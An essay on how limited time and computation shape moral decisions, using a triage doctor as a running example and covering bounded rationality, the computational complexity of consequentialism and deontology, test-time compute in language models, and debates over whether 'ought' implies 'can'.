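# How limits on time and computation shape moral decisions

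## Moral deliberation as a search that costs time and effort

Moral deliberation is the thinking someone does to decide what they ought to do. It takes time and attention, or computing power when a machine does it, and all of these are limited. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied whether people and machines reach different moral conclusions when these resources run short, which way the conclusions shift, and whether they get worse.

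A doctor comes on duty alone at night, finds ten patients waiting, and has about three minutes to decide whom to treat first. She could see them in 3,628,800 different orders, and considering one order a second would take six weeks. Instead, she looks round the room, picks out the two or three people who seem worst, guesses how long each can wait, and starts. Suppose that with an hour to think she would have started with someone else. At which step did the shortage of time change her choice?

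In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon challenged the economic theory of the day, which assumed a chooser who knows every alternative and all its possible outcomes. This chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each alternative, and picks the one with the highest total. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could, when choices are complex. He wanted a theory for agents with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have. He called such decision making, by an agent with limited time, information and computing power, "bounded rationality", a term the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* dates to 1957. These limits can affect how the agent lists alternatives, works out their outcomes, and searches for the highest total.

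### Three places where a limit acts

The doctor chooses only among options she has thought of. Simon called these the "considered" alternatives, and they may be far fewer than the alternatives open to her. She may never think of waking the surgeon asleep upstairs, or of asking a nurse to put two patients on oxygen while she sees a third. Psychologists call the process of thinking of options "option generation". *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* defines it as forming a mental representation of a candidate for action, so even a possibility in plain view is not an option until someone thinks of it. The method in *A pragmatist approach to clinical ethics support* sets aside time for this step. After a group has framed its dilemma as a choice between two courses of action, the participants must look for others, realistic or not.

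Sometimes nothing is lost when an option never comes to mind. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice* discusses vegans who do not even think of eating animal products when they choose a meal. And it would not reflect well on the doctor if letting a rude patient die came to mind as a way to shorten the queue.

The doctor also has to work out what would follow from the options she does consider, and she will leave most of that work undone too. Simon took the same approach to chess, where eight moves by each player from a position in the middle of a game allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. He looked for clearly won positions and explored only the lines that seemed to lead to them, which cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

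The discarded lines matter in some cases, and *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) constructs a small one. A planner moderates a network of five people: two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" between them. It can sanction the extremists alone, or the connector as well. Sanctions cause resentment that fades slowly, so some of their harm comes late. The planner scores each action by the polarisation and disagreement that follow, with zero as the best possible score. When it looks two steps ahead, sanctioning the extremists alone scores −0.297 and sanctioning all three scores −0.088, so it picks the harsher action. When it looks ten steps ahead, the scores are −0.581 and −0.715, so it picks the milder one, which also scores better when the planner looks ahead without limit. Its values are the same throughout. If the planner saves effort by lumping the extremists and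 the connector into one group, it has to treat them all alike, so it cannot choose the better action however far it looks ahead. The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such reversals are possible.

Kanwal and colleagues also assume that looking one step further ahead takes more work when one keeps track of more people and more links between them. So a doctor who can do only a fixed amount of work, and who considers all ten patients in the waiting room, cannot look very far ahead for any of them.

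Lastly, the search can stop early. In Simon's example, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and cannot know what the next buyer will bid. The seller therefore sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. Searching only until an option is good enough is called satisficing. The threshold, which Simon called the aspiration level, rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. The doctor might stop searching when she finds a patient so ill that nobody could blame her for starting with that patient.

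A satisficer's choice depends on the order in which they encounter the options. For someone selling a house, the market sets that order, but for a doctor choosing whom to treat first in a waiting room, it may depend on who sits nearest the door. Two doctors with the same values and the same threshold can therefore treat different patients first if they enter by different doors.

An obvious reply is that the doctor should search for exactly as long as further search is worth the time and effort. Economists have often taken this view, and it is developed in resource rationality, the idea of making the best use of limited thinking while counting the time and effort that thinking takes. Classical theory leaves out that time and effort. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with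 the theory, the bettor has to compute the digit, even if computing it costs more than the prize. Simon doubted the reply because choosers generally do not know how much effort further search would take or what it would yield, and he thought satisficing useful for exactly that reason.

### Random error and error in one direction

In practice the doctor will probably use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores some of the available information, such as "worst breathing first". This does not necessarily make her less accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that when researchers had few cases to learn from, simple rules such as counting the points for and against often predicted new cases better than linear regression, the standard statistical method.

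The kind of error a shortcut causes matters more for the rest of the argument. Some errors are random, as when a tired doctor makes a choice she would make differently if she could run the same night again. Over many nights, these errors fall on everyone about equally. Other errors are systematic, as when a doctor always starts with whoever complains loudest. This puts quiet patients at a disadvantage every night, and hiring more doctors with the same habit does not correct it.

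When errors are measured by the square of their size, the average error is the sum of three parts: one from consistently missing in the same direction (bias), one from scatter (variance), and a remainder that no method can remove. Reducing one part often increases another, so a biased rule can still have the smaller total error. In many moral choices, however, a decision is either right or wrong and every miss counts the same, as when a doctor must pick the right patient. The average error is then no longer a simple sum, because bias and variance multiply each other's effects.

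### Consequences, rules and agreements

Philosophers disagree about what the doctor is searching for. Consequentialists judge her options by their results, so they think she should treat the ten patients in the order that leads to the least death and suffering overall. If three others would die because she spent the time on one long operation, they would count that heavily against the operation.

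Deontological reasoning starts from duties and prohibitions. On this view, a doctor may not take a patient off a ventilator without consent to free it for two others, even if more people would survive, and a promise to see someone next matters in itself. Kanwal and colleagues observe that such rules save work because she can rule out whole classes of action before comparing the rest.

Contractualism is the view that the right action is the one the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. The contractualist doctor asks which way of running the queue all ten could accept, and gives special attention to the person with the strongest objection. Kanwal and colleagues turn this into a calculation by choosing the action under which the worst-off person does best, though they call their versions of all these theories caricatures.

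Most experiments on the subject use trolley cases. The two standard ones go back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. Either action kills one person and saves five, yet most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man. Psychologists use the term "sacrificial dilemma" for cases like these, in which harming one person would save several others. The consequentialist choice, which many papers label "utilitarian", is the one that saves more people. The deontological choice keeps to a rule against harming. Both labels describe only the choice and not the reasoning behind it, since someone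 may push the man without having calculated anything.

The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process model, on which fast processing tends to give deontological judgments and slow processing consequentialist ones, grew out of trolley cases. These cases are convenient because the experimenter controls everything, but participants are given both options and told what each will lead to. A participant in a hurry therefore has little chance to overlook an option or a distant consequence, which are the mistakes the doctor is most likely to make. The main thing that can still vary is how long participants spend weighing what they have been given.

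Random error in these experiments can also look like a change in people's moral views. Suppose that 80 per cent of people, given time, refuse to push the man, and that time pressure makes one person in five choose at random between the two answers. The share who refuse then falls to 74 per cent, and time pressure seems to have made people more consequentialist. If 80 per cent would turn the trolley in the switch case, the same random answering also lowers that share to 74 per cent, and time pressure seems to have made people less consequentialist. An experimenter who uses only one of the two cases could easily mistake this random error for a change in values.

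### Thinking time in language models

Researchers can also vary the length of deliberation in language models by changing test-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question rather than the computation used to train it. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, distinguish several ways of adding more. In sequential scaling, the model works longer on one line of thought, as the doctor does when she takes another minute. In parallel scaling, it makes several separate attempts and, for example, gives the most common answer, which is more like polling seven colleagues. Developers now widely use extra test-time compute, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

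Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text that a model writes while working towards an answer, and their number measures how long it reasoned. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per answer. In one sample record, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens that the model produced were reasoning tokens. Users pay for these tokens but cannot read them through OpenAI's programming interface. They can choose an effort setting, from "none" to "xhigh" on models that offer the full range, and they can cap the total number of tokens. If the model reaches the cap while still reasoning, the user may pay for the work and get no answer. Similarly, the doctor could spend her three minutes comparing patients without reaching a decision.

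Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes an arrangement in which the user sets an effort level as a loose guide, and the model decides for each request whether to reason and how much. It may answer a simple factual question without any reasoning.

Token counts are easy to collect, but they may be a poor measure of how hard a question was. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how these models reason. Some of the studies it covers found that the length of the reasoning often depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, and that models cut their reasoning short on the hardest problems even with plenty of budget left.

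### What would count as a better conclusion

In mathematics, one can check whether longer thought helped because there is an agreed answer key. Agarwal and colleagues tested eight models on competition problems with whole-number answers and on multiple-choice science questions, comparing shorter and longer attempts at the same questions. On the harder half, Qwen3-32B was right in 22 per cent of its short attempts and 45 per cent of its long ones, while DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 61 per cent to 48. Nobody assigned the lengths, so some attempts may have been long because the model had already gone wrong.

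The doctor has no list of correct answers to check a decision against. Simon had already noticed that calling one way of deciding more rational than another requires a broader criterion that covers both. Kanwal and colleagues define "moral regret" as the gap between what a limited agent achieves and what an unlimited one would have achieved, but they can calculate it only because they first specified how much each outcome is worth. Overthinking is further reasoning that makes an answer worse by a stated standard, or takes more time and effort without improving it. Even this term can't be applied clearly in ethics until someone states the standard. Four such standards are available.

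One way to evaluate a hurried decision is to compare it with an unhurried one. For example, we could show the doctor the same ten charts on a free afternoon and see whether she picks the same patient. This test is easy to run and catches slips, but it assumes that the slower judgment is better, so it can't show whether taking more time helps.

Testing whether a doctor's choices are consistent across irrelevant changes requires no such assumption. If the charts are shuffled or the patients' names are changed, her choice should stay the same. The test detects random variation, and it also detects a doctor who chooses whichever patient is nearest the door. A doctor who always puts the youngest first will still pass, whether or not that is right. Someone also has to decide which changes are irrelevant, including whether a change in a patient's age is.

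A third measure is how well a choice fits the agent's own stated principles. If the doctor says that urgency alone decides, one can check her choices against that rule without relying on anyone else's ethics. But her principles may be bad, or so vague that any choice fits them. She may also have changed them afterwards to match what she did.

The remaining measure is the results for those affected, such as how many of the ten patients were alive a month later. Patients would probably care about this measure most. But a good decision can turn out badly through bad luck, someone has to choose which results to count, and consequentialists will accept the measure more readily than deontologists. Trolley experiments have no such results to measure, because no real people are affected.

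A single night's decisions can also do better on one measure and worse on another. If the doctor breaks her promise to see a patient next, and this saves two people who would otherwise have died, she has done better judged by results but worse judged by her own principle that promises are binding.

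## How hard moral theories are to compute

The doctor with ten patients and three minutes leaves most of her search unfinished, and some problems would require a search that no amount of time is enough to finish. Computer scientists study how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A few have applied their methods to moral theories to find out whether anyone could follow such a theory exactly.

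### A clinic with ten hours

A clinic has 10 hours of operating time and three patients. The first needs 6 hours and would gain 13 units of benefit. The other two need 5 hours each and would gain 10 each. If the manager starts with whoever gains most per hour, the first patient is treated first, at about 2.2 units an hour against 2 for the others. The remaining 4 hours are too few to treat either of the others, so the total benefit is 13. Treating the other two patients instead uses all 10 hours and yields 20.

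The manager could be certain of finding the best set by checking every possible one. Each patient is either in or out, so every extra patient doubles the number of sets. There are 8 sets for three patients, 1,024 for ten, and more than a billion for thirty. Because this growth is exponential, a computer a thousand times faster would let her add only about ten more patients in the same time. In polynomial growth, the number of steps rises only as a fixed power of the number of patients. For example, comparing every patient with every other takes fewer than n<sup>2</sup> steps for n patients, which is under 100 for ten patients and under 900 for thirty.

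Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, and intractable otherwise. The clinic's problem, known as the knapsack problem, is "NP-hard". NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" is quick to check given the right evidence. "Can the clinic reach a benefit of 20?" is in NP because anyone given a list of patients can add up their hours and benefits. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every question in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

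That result applies to the worst case, and this clinic's problem is much easier. If operations last whole hours, the manager can draw a table with a row for each patient and a column for each number of hours from 1 to 10. In each cell she writes the greatest benefit she can get in that many hours from the patients considered so far. Each cell takes one comparison, between leaving the new patient out and adding that patient's benefit to the best total for the remaining hours. Thirty patients then take 300 comparisons instead of a billion. The method becomes slow only when she must measure time very finely, since each further decimal place makes the table ten times wider.

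She could also accept an approximation. Choosing patients by benefit per hour alone guarantees nothing, because a one-hour patient with a benefit of 3 would leave no room for a ten-hour patient with a benefit of 20. Instead, she can add patients in order of benefit per hour until one does not fit, compare that set with the single patient who would gain most, and take the better of the two. If every patient would fit into the day alone, this always yields at least half the best possible total. The set and the first patient who did not fit are together worth at least as much as the best ten-hour day, because they have the highest benefit per hour, so one of the two must be worth at least half. In the example, the set is worth 13 and the patient 10, which together exceed 20. A more elaborate method rounds the benefits before filling in a table, and for thirty patients it guarantees 99 per cent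 of the best total in under three million steps.

These guarantees cover the total benefit but not who receives it. Two sets of patients may have almost the same total benefit and no patients in common. The guarantees also don't help much with a prohibition, since a plan either breaks the rule against killing or does not.

### What each theory asks its followers to work out

*On the computational complexity of ethics*, by the philosopher Jakob Stenseke (2024), collects results on how hard consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics are to compute. Stenseke treats each theory as a source of computational problems and asks how much work it takes to solve them exactly in the worst case.

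Stenseke begins his analysis of consequentialism with an agent who has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports the value of any outcome in one step. Choosing the best of ten single actions takes ten questions. The agent needs many more when actions can change each other's effects, as when two drugs that each help a patient do harm together. Ten actions allow 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 sequences if order also matters. The agent has to ask about every one, because Stenseke allows the value of a combination to be unrelated to the values of its parts. The clinic problem was easier because the benefits could be added together.

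Real agents have no oracle, so they must predict what will happen. One tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probabilities of which others. Stenseke draws one for a trolley case with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether it is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed and whether someone pulls the lever. Eight variables have only 256 combinations. But for large networks with no restriction on their structure, computing exact probabilities is NP-hard, and so is approximating them within a guaranteed margin. If each event depends only on the one before it, computing exact probabilities takes polynomial time.

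The difficulty rises again when the world keeps changing and the agent sees only part of it. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is then PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists believe these are harder than anything in NP. With no limit on how far ahead the agent must look, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

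Deontology seems to need much less computation, since an agent with a stored rule for every situation can look up the right one in a single step. This works only if the agent can recognise which situation it is in and someone has made sure that the rule suits every situation of that kind. Stenseke analyses the Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you". Checking each possible action against one's own preferences is quick, but a judge who would hate to go to prison could then never send anyone there. Checking each action against everyone else's preferences takes more steps, though still a polynomial number, and requires the judge to know what they all want.

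Rules that everyone could accept are harder to find, because what suits one person depends on what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, and so is getting reliably close to it. Anyone who did virtual bargaining exactly, by working out in their head what the affected parties would agree to, would face the same obstacle. Shared signals such as traffic lights make coordination easier. Drivers who obey the lights are in a "correlated equilibrium". Finding some correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial time, though finding the best one is usually NP-hard.

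People also have to guess what others expect of them. An agent who considers four models of the other party at each of four levels ("she thinks that I think...") must solve 256 planning problems. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games, which found that people's reasoning averaged about 1.5 levels.

In one of his examples, limited computing power improves the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, yet both do better if neither does. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other from the start. They have nothing to lose by betraying in the last round, so they have nothing to lose in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The game theorist Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the rounds can sustain cooperation.

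Virtue ethics asks people to develop a good character through practice, and Stenseke analyses the part of this that consists of learning from examples. Suppose a learner has a million candidate rules for telling courageous acts from others, and one of them is right. The number of labelled examples that will suffice is

(1/ε) × ln(H/δ),

where H is the number of candidate rules, ε the error rate the learner will accept, and δ the acceptable chance of failure. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a 1 per cent chance of failure, about 370 examples are enough. A thousand times as many candidate rules would raise this only to about 510. Finding a rule that fits the examples can still be NP-hard, and the guarantee lapses if new cases differ in kind from the old ones. Once the learner has the rule, applying it may be quick, so most of the cost falls in training instead of at the moment of decision.

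Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This follows if a perfect machine must solve every case exactly, however large, but the conclusion has little bearing on a machine or a doctor with ten patients.

### Are rules cheaper?

The few direct comparisons disagree. Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, found hedonism the least complex of three approaches, and consequentialism and deontology equally complex. According to *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the amount of computation in his model depends on the number of agents, the number of available actions and the time horizon, and it grows exponentially. For example, three agents with four options each can make 64 joint moves in a turn, which allows about a billion different histories over five turns.

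*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) compares how hard it is to decide whether a finished plan satisfies each of six moral principles, and finds large differences. The paper represents a plan as a list of actions and gives every action and every resulting fact a number for how good or bad it is. Pulling the trolley lever gets 0, and pushing the man off the bridge gets −1. The principle of double effect permits harm as a side effect of pursuing a good enough aim, but never as a means to it. Another principle, taken from Isaac Asimov's robot stories, forbids both causing harm and standing by when one could prevent it. Checking a plan against double effect, or against either of two other principles, is "co-NP-complete". This means roughly that a violation is quick to confirm once someone points it out, but showing that there is none may take exponential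 time.

| Principle | What the checker must examine | Difficulty | Pull the lever? | Push the man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | The number on each action | Linear in the plan's length | Yes | No |
| Do no harm | Every way of leaving out some actions | co-NP-complete | No | No |
| No harm as a means | Every way of removing some effects | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
| Double effect | The same, plus four quick conditions | co-NP-complete | Yes | No |
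| Utilitarianism | Every state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete | Yes | Yes |
| Asimov's rule | Every alternative plan | PSPACE-complete | No | No |

Stenseke reports the same levels of difficulty from the journal article that Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel published in 2020.

Deontology takes little computation here because the modeller has already decided that pushing is bad, and the checker only reads off the number. A rule against causing harm takes more, because the checker has to work out what would have happened otherwise. Lindner and colleagues give the example of someone who switches on a lamp and lights a candle to see an object. If only one light is removed, the object is still visible, so the checker has to remove both to find that lighting the room was the means of seeing it. It therefore has to try combinations, and their number doubles with each additional action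 or effect that might matter.

This affects how far the result applies to trolley experiments. In Lindner and colleagues' scheme, the rule against harming in those experiments is closer to the principles that are hard to compute than to the one that is easy. They even class "do no harm" as consequentialist, because it depends on an action's effects. But participants have to do little of this computation, because the experimenter has told them what causes what.

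Intentions can also be hard to compute. Double effect depends on what the agent intends, and in the model the agent's goals are part of the input, so reading them takes almost no time. But someone judging another person's conduct has to infer their goals from their actions, a problem of uncertain inference like those in Bayesian networks. Duties to help are even harder to check. Asimov's rule is as hard to check as utilitarianism, because showing that nobody could have prevented a harm means ruling out every other plan.

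All these results concern checking an existing plan. But a doctor who has promised to see a patient by six o'clock must first find a plan that keeps the promise. In this model, finding a plan is PSPACE-complete even when every action is allowed.

The two analyses disagree mainly because they define deontology differently. Reynolds's deontologist apparently has to trace an action's consequences over time, whereas the one in Lindner and colleagues' model reads a label. Rules take little computation to follow when they mention only things that are easy to observe.

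*Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (Stenseke and Balkenius, 2022) compares the running times of algorithms in a simulation. The program made 300 decisions across ten situations. Each available action had a fixed value, drawn at random between −40 and +40, which the program could learn only by trying the action. One algorithm tried every action, then at each decision compared all the values it had recorded and chose the highest. Another satisficed, repeating the first action it found with a positive value. A third explored like the first but saved the best action for each situation as a rule to follow. The satisficing algorithm was much faster than the first but obtained lower values. The third reached the best values in a twentieth of the first algorithm's time.

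The program takes fewer steps here because it stores an answer, which a consequentialist can do as easily as a deontologist. Storing the answer was safe because the same ten situations kept returning and the values never changed. The program also learned that an action was worth −40 by performing it, and the step count leaves out that harm, which would matter outside a simulation.

### From "intractable" to "not what minds do"

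In 2008, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij defended the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that a model of a mental ability must be tractable, because a model that requires more resources than brains have must be wrong. Stenseke extends the thesis to moral thinking, which would imply that people do not follow a moral theory if following it exactly is intractable. He also proposes that theories meant to guide action should require people to solve only tractable problems, though a theory that nobody can compute might still be true.

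The inference works against a model in which people always find the exact answer, however large the case, but few psychologists would claim that people do this. Defenders of less ambitious models can reply that hard cases are rare or that people only approximate the answer.

The clinic example supports the first reply. If the managers' working day contains only a few whole hours, the NP-hardness of the knapsack problem does not refute the claim that they maximise total benefit. Van Rooij's version of the thesis allows for this. It lets the amount of computation grow exponentially with one part of the problem, provided that this part stays small and the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the whole. The modeller must then show that the part stays small in the situations people face. Stenseke points out that a network of causes simple enough to compute may not match the real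 causes. Finding out how often hard cases arise requires studying places such as hospitals and courtrooms, because a worst-case proof does not establish their frequency.

Approximation also works for the clinic, where the manager can guarantee at least half the best total, or even 99 per cent of it. For Bayesian networks in general, approximation with a guarantee is itself NP-hard. People may rely instead on guesses without guarantees, which are good in familiar cases and poor elsewhere. If so, the claim that people approximately maximise welfare predicts very little until someone specifies how they guess.

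A tractable method may also be too slow for a person in a hurry. The doctor needs 45 comparisons to check each of her ten patients against every other. At five seconds each, they take three minutes and 45 seconds, but she has only three minutes. Complexity classes describe how work grows with the size of a problem, so they are little help in judging whether a small problem can be solved before a tight deadline.

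These results also do not predict that people under time pressure will switch from weighing consequences to following rules. Exact consequentialism requires a great deal of computation in general, but in a trolley case it only requires comparing five deaths with one. A person in a hurry could do that as easily as recall a prohibition.

### What the halting problem rules out

In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) makes a more sweeping argument based on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Passamonti holds that a moral agent must reach a decision in all circumstances and in time, and that nobody can be certain in advance that a machine which infers its moral principles from data will do so. He concludes that such machines cannot be moral agents.

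Passamonti's example is a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at a base. Its commitments are to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, it detects civilians next to the target and has to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it carries out the strike without having decided to. Passamonti imagines a "Moral Checking Machine" that would determine in advance whether the drone will reach a decision, and uses Turing's proof to argue that no such machine is possible.

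Turing's result concerns arbitrary programs, as Stenseke notes, and it is often easy to prove that a particular program stops. A designer can guarantee that the drone stops calculating by adding a timer. After two seconds, the drone acts on the best option it has found, or aborts if it has found none. The timer does not depend on the principles the drone has learned, so it works even if nobody understands them. A checker can also find out whether the drone will decide within a million steps by running a copy for that many steps on the same input. Whether a program will stop is undecidable in general only when there is no time limit, and an agent with a deadline does not need to answer that question.

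Passamonti might reply that acting when a timer runs out is not deciding. But he assumes that a human operator in the same position would always decide, and people sometimes freeze. If a moral agent must be guaranteed in advance to decide in every possible case, he would need to show that people meet that condition too. His example does show that the choice of fallback matters, because his drone strikes if it runs out of time, and its designers could have made it abort instead.

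## What an agent with limited time ought to do

Suppose the doctor with ten patients would have had the best results by starting with one particular patient. An hour with the charts would have shown her this, but she had three minutes and started with someone else. On the simplest form of utilitarianism, she acted wrongly, because an act is right only if no alternative would have had better results. Critics object that such a theory is no use to her, because she cannot apply it before she has to act. The philosopher Mark Timmons, for example, holds that a moral theory should specify a procedure that people can use despite their limitations.

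The objection usually concerns facts the agent does not have, such as how a patient will respond to a drug. When time is short, it also applies to conclusions the doctor could have drawn from the charts in front of her with more time.

### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that critics of act-utilitarianism confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The shorter of two routes is the one that covers less distance. Drivers find it by following signs, but that doesn't show the definition is wrong. Similarly, an act's results could make it right even if people should rarely choose by calculating results.

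Two later philosophers developed this idea. R. M. Hare distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned growing up. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best to have, and settle conflicts between them. Hare imagined an "archangel" with unlimited knowledge and speed who could do all its thinking at the critical level. People cannot, so they need good principles ready for when time is short. Peter Railton described a "sophisticated consequentialist", who accepts that results determine what is right but does not always deliberate about them. In his example, a man flies to see his unhappy wife when donating the fare to charity could have done more good. Railton thought that someone with such commitments might still do more good over a lifetime than someone who weighed the results of every decision.

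In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) calls views of this type indirect utilitarianism. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a way of deciding that relies mainly on rules.

Bales's distinction shows that a theory can be true even if it is hard to apply. But the doctor still needs a procedure, and someone has to work out which one has good results.

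### Does expected utility help?

Many utilitarians recommend choosing the act with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted total that Simon doubted people could work out in complex choices. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that this proposal makes the difficulty worse. He starts with the philosopher Frank Jackson's case, which seems to favour the proposal. Dr. Jill can give her patient John one of three drugs. She knows that one of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but not which is which.

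| Prescription | Possible results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Complete cure (+100) or death (−100), equally likely | 0 |
| Drug B | Cure with side effects (+75) | 75 |
| Drug C | Complete cure (+100) or death (−100), equally likely | 0 |
| Nothing | Continued illness (−50) | −50 |

B seems the reasonable choice and has the highest expected utility, but prescribing it is certainly wrong if only the act with the best actual results is right.

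Feldman replies that the calculation is easy only because the example supplies four options and all their numbers. A real doctor in the United States can prescribe at least 24,000 drugs, which makes about 288 million pairs before she considers doses. To find the option with the highest expected utility, she would have to list every way the world might go after each one. Feldman imagines a patient who takes aspirin, feels much better by the next morning, and then fathers a child who grows up to be as bad as Hitler. The doctor would also need a value and a probability for each outcome, and the patient would die before she finished. To find the option with the best actual results, she would need to know only what each one would lead to.

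This is hard to dispute as a point about exact calculation, and it fits the results on how hard it is to compute probabilities in large networks of causes. Feldman's critics answer that nobody needs to calculate exactly. Elizabeth Harman, commenting on his paper, suggested that people may be able to tell which option has the highest expected utility without working it out. Feldman doubted that anyone but a mathematical prodigy could do this. But Jill does not need precise numbers. With the values in the table, drug A beats B only if it is more than seven times as likely to cure John as to kill him, and a doctor can often rule that out at a glance. She still has to narrow down the options first, and Feldman's point about the 24,000 drugs applies to that step.

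The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted that people can rarely assign exact probabilities and wrote that "our imprecise methods must just serve their turn". Feldman answers that if guessing is good enough, utilitarians could have kept the original theory and guessed which act would have the best actual results. Jill's case suggests that expected utility is still the better thing to guess at, though estimating it saves her no work. If she guesses which drug will do the most good, she picks A or C, and half of such guesses kill the patient. If she roughly estimates expected utility, she picks B.

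Smith (2011), in *The “Prospective View” of Obligation*, shows that the same problem can return when the agent knows even less. Harry, a doctor, can leave a patient's tremor alone or try one of two treatments. He has no idea how likely the various outcomes are, but a reliable colleague has told him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. At worst, doing nothing would mean a loss of 30 units, including the use of a foot. The treatments could mean a loss of 110 or 160, including the use of a hand. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still do nothing, because its worst possible result is the least bad. So if Jill's case is a reason to give up actual results for expected value, Harry's is a reason to give up expected value for a rule about worst cases. An agent with still less information would need yet another rule. Smith concludes that cases like Jill's cannot establish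 any single standard of what people ought to do.

Smith was criticising Michael Zimmerman's view that people ought to do whatever has the highest expected value on their evidence, even if they cannot work out what that is. Zimmerman admits that this is unhelpful advice, but says he never adopted the view to be helpful. Smith replies that expected value seemed plausible in Jill's case only because Jill could use it.

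In *Action Guidance and Rational Decision Procedures* (2012), the philosopher Richard Chappell argues against trying to write moral instructions that anyone can follow, however confused or reckless. Such instructions would have to demand so little that people who followed them would often act badly. He asks instead what it would be rational for a limited agent to do on the evidence available. This seems the right way to treat a deadline. Advice to a doctor should allow for the fact that any doctor would struggle to read ten charts in three minutes, but it need not allow for a doctor's indifference to rude patients.

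Smith (2018), in *Making Morality Work*, proposes a two-tier moral theory. The upper tier explains what makes acts right, and the lower tier is a coordinated set of easier guides for choosing acts. Clarke-Doane (2021), in *From Non-Usability to Non-Factualism*, describes Smith's theory as almost universally usable, but argues that no moral theory can be usable by everyone in the sense that matters most for action.

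### Wrong, or only unlucky?

The doctor was able to walk over to the man by the window, but it is less clear whether she was able to pick the best patient. This matters because many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do.

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) argues that people generally cannot produce the best consequences. A novice can make every move in some series that would beat Anatoly Karpov, the former world chess champion, but she cannot beat him. On this account, a person can do something only if choosing to do it would make success much more likely. If people cannot produce the best consequences, and "ought" implies "can", then it is not true that they always ought to produce them.

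Erik Carlson replied in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999) with the example of a safe that has a ten-digit combination. Someone who does not know the combination can still dial any ten digits, including the right ones, and would open the safe by doing so. Carlson therefore doubts that ignorance makes people unable to produce the best results. Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, makes the case harder by allowing only one attempt and no time to discover the combination. (At five seconds a try, going through all ten billion would take nearly 1,600 years.)

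Andrić agrees with Howard-Snyder that the person cannot open the safe in the sense that matters. Otherwise we could all write an article explaining how to cure AIDS, since we can all type the words, and morality would presumably require us to. Opening the safe by luck would not prove that the person could open it in this sense. Southwood and Wiens argue in *"Actual" does not imply "feasible"* that something people achieved by a fluke may not have been feasible.

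The person at the safe lacks a fact that no amount of thinking would supply. The novice can see the whole board but mostly lacks the ability to work out good moves before her clock runs out. The doctor is closer to the novice, because she has the charts.

Even so, Andrić thinks that consequentialism survives the argument. He takes it to state the condition under which an act is obligatory, not to command people to "produce the best consequences". On this reading, the doctor's duty was to start with the man by the window. She could do that, so "ought" implies "can" does not rule out that duty. But Andrić does not think this defense succeeds in the end. He argues in a later chapter that the reasons for accepting "ought" implies "can" also count against duties of this kind.

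Those who say that the doctor did wrong can point to how people respond to advice. Suppose a nurse who has read the charts runs in and tells her to start with the man by the window. The doctor would take this as the answer to the question she had been asking. If her duty depended only on what she could work out in three minutes, the nurse would have given her a new duty instead of informing her of one she already had. This view also explains why she might review the night's decisions afterwards to find out what she should have done.

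The best argument that Jill does nothing wrong is Zimmerman's. Jill, a conscientious doctor, prescribes drug B to her patient John, certain that it is not the best drug. If only the best act is right, she is knowingly doing wrong, and she would have to gamble with John's life to have any chance of acting rightly. Zimmerman finds this absurd because he thinks conscientious people never deliberately do what they believe to be wrong.

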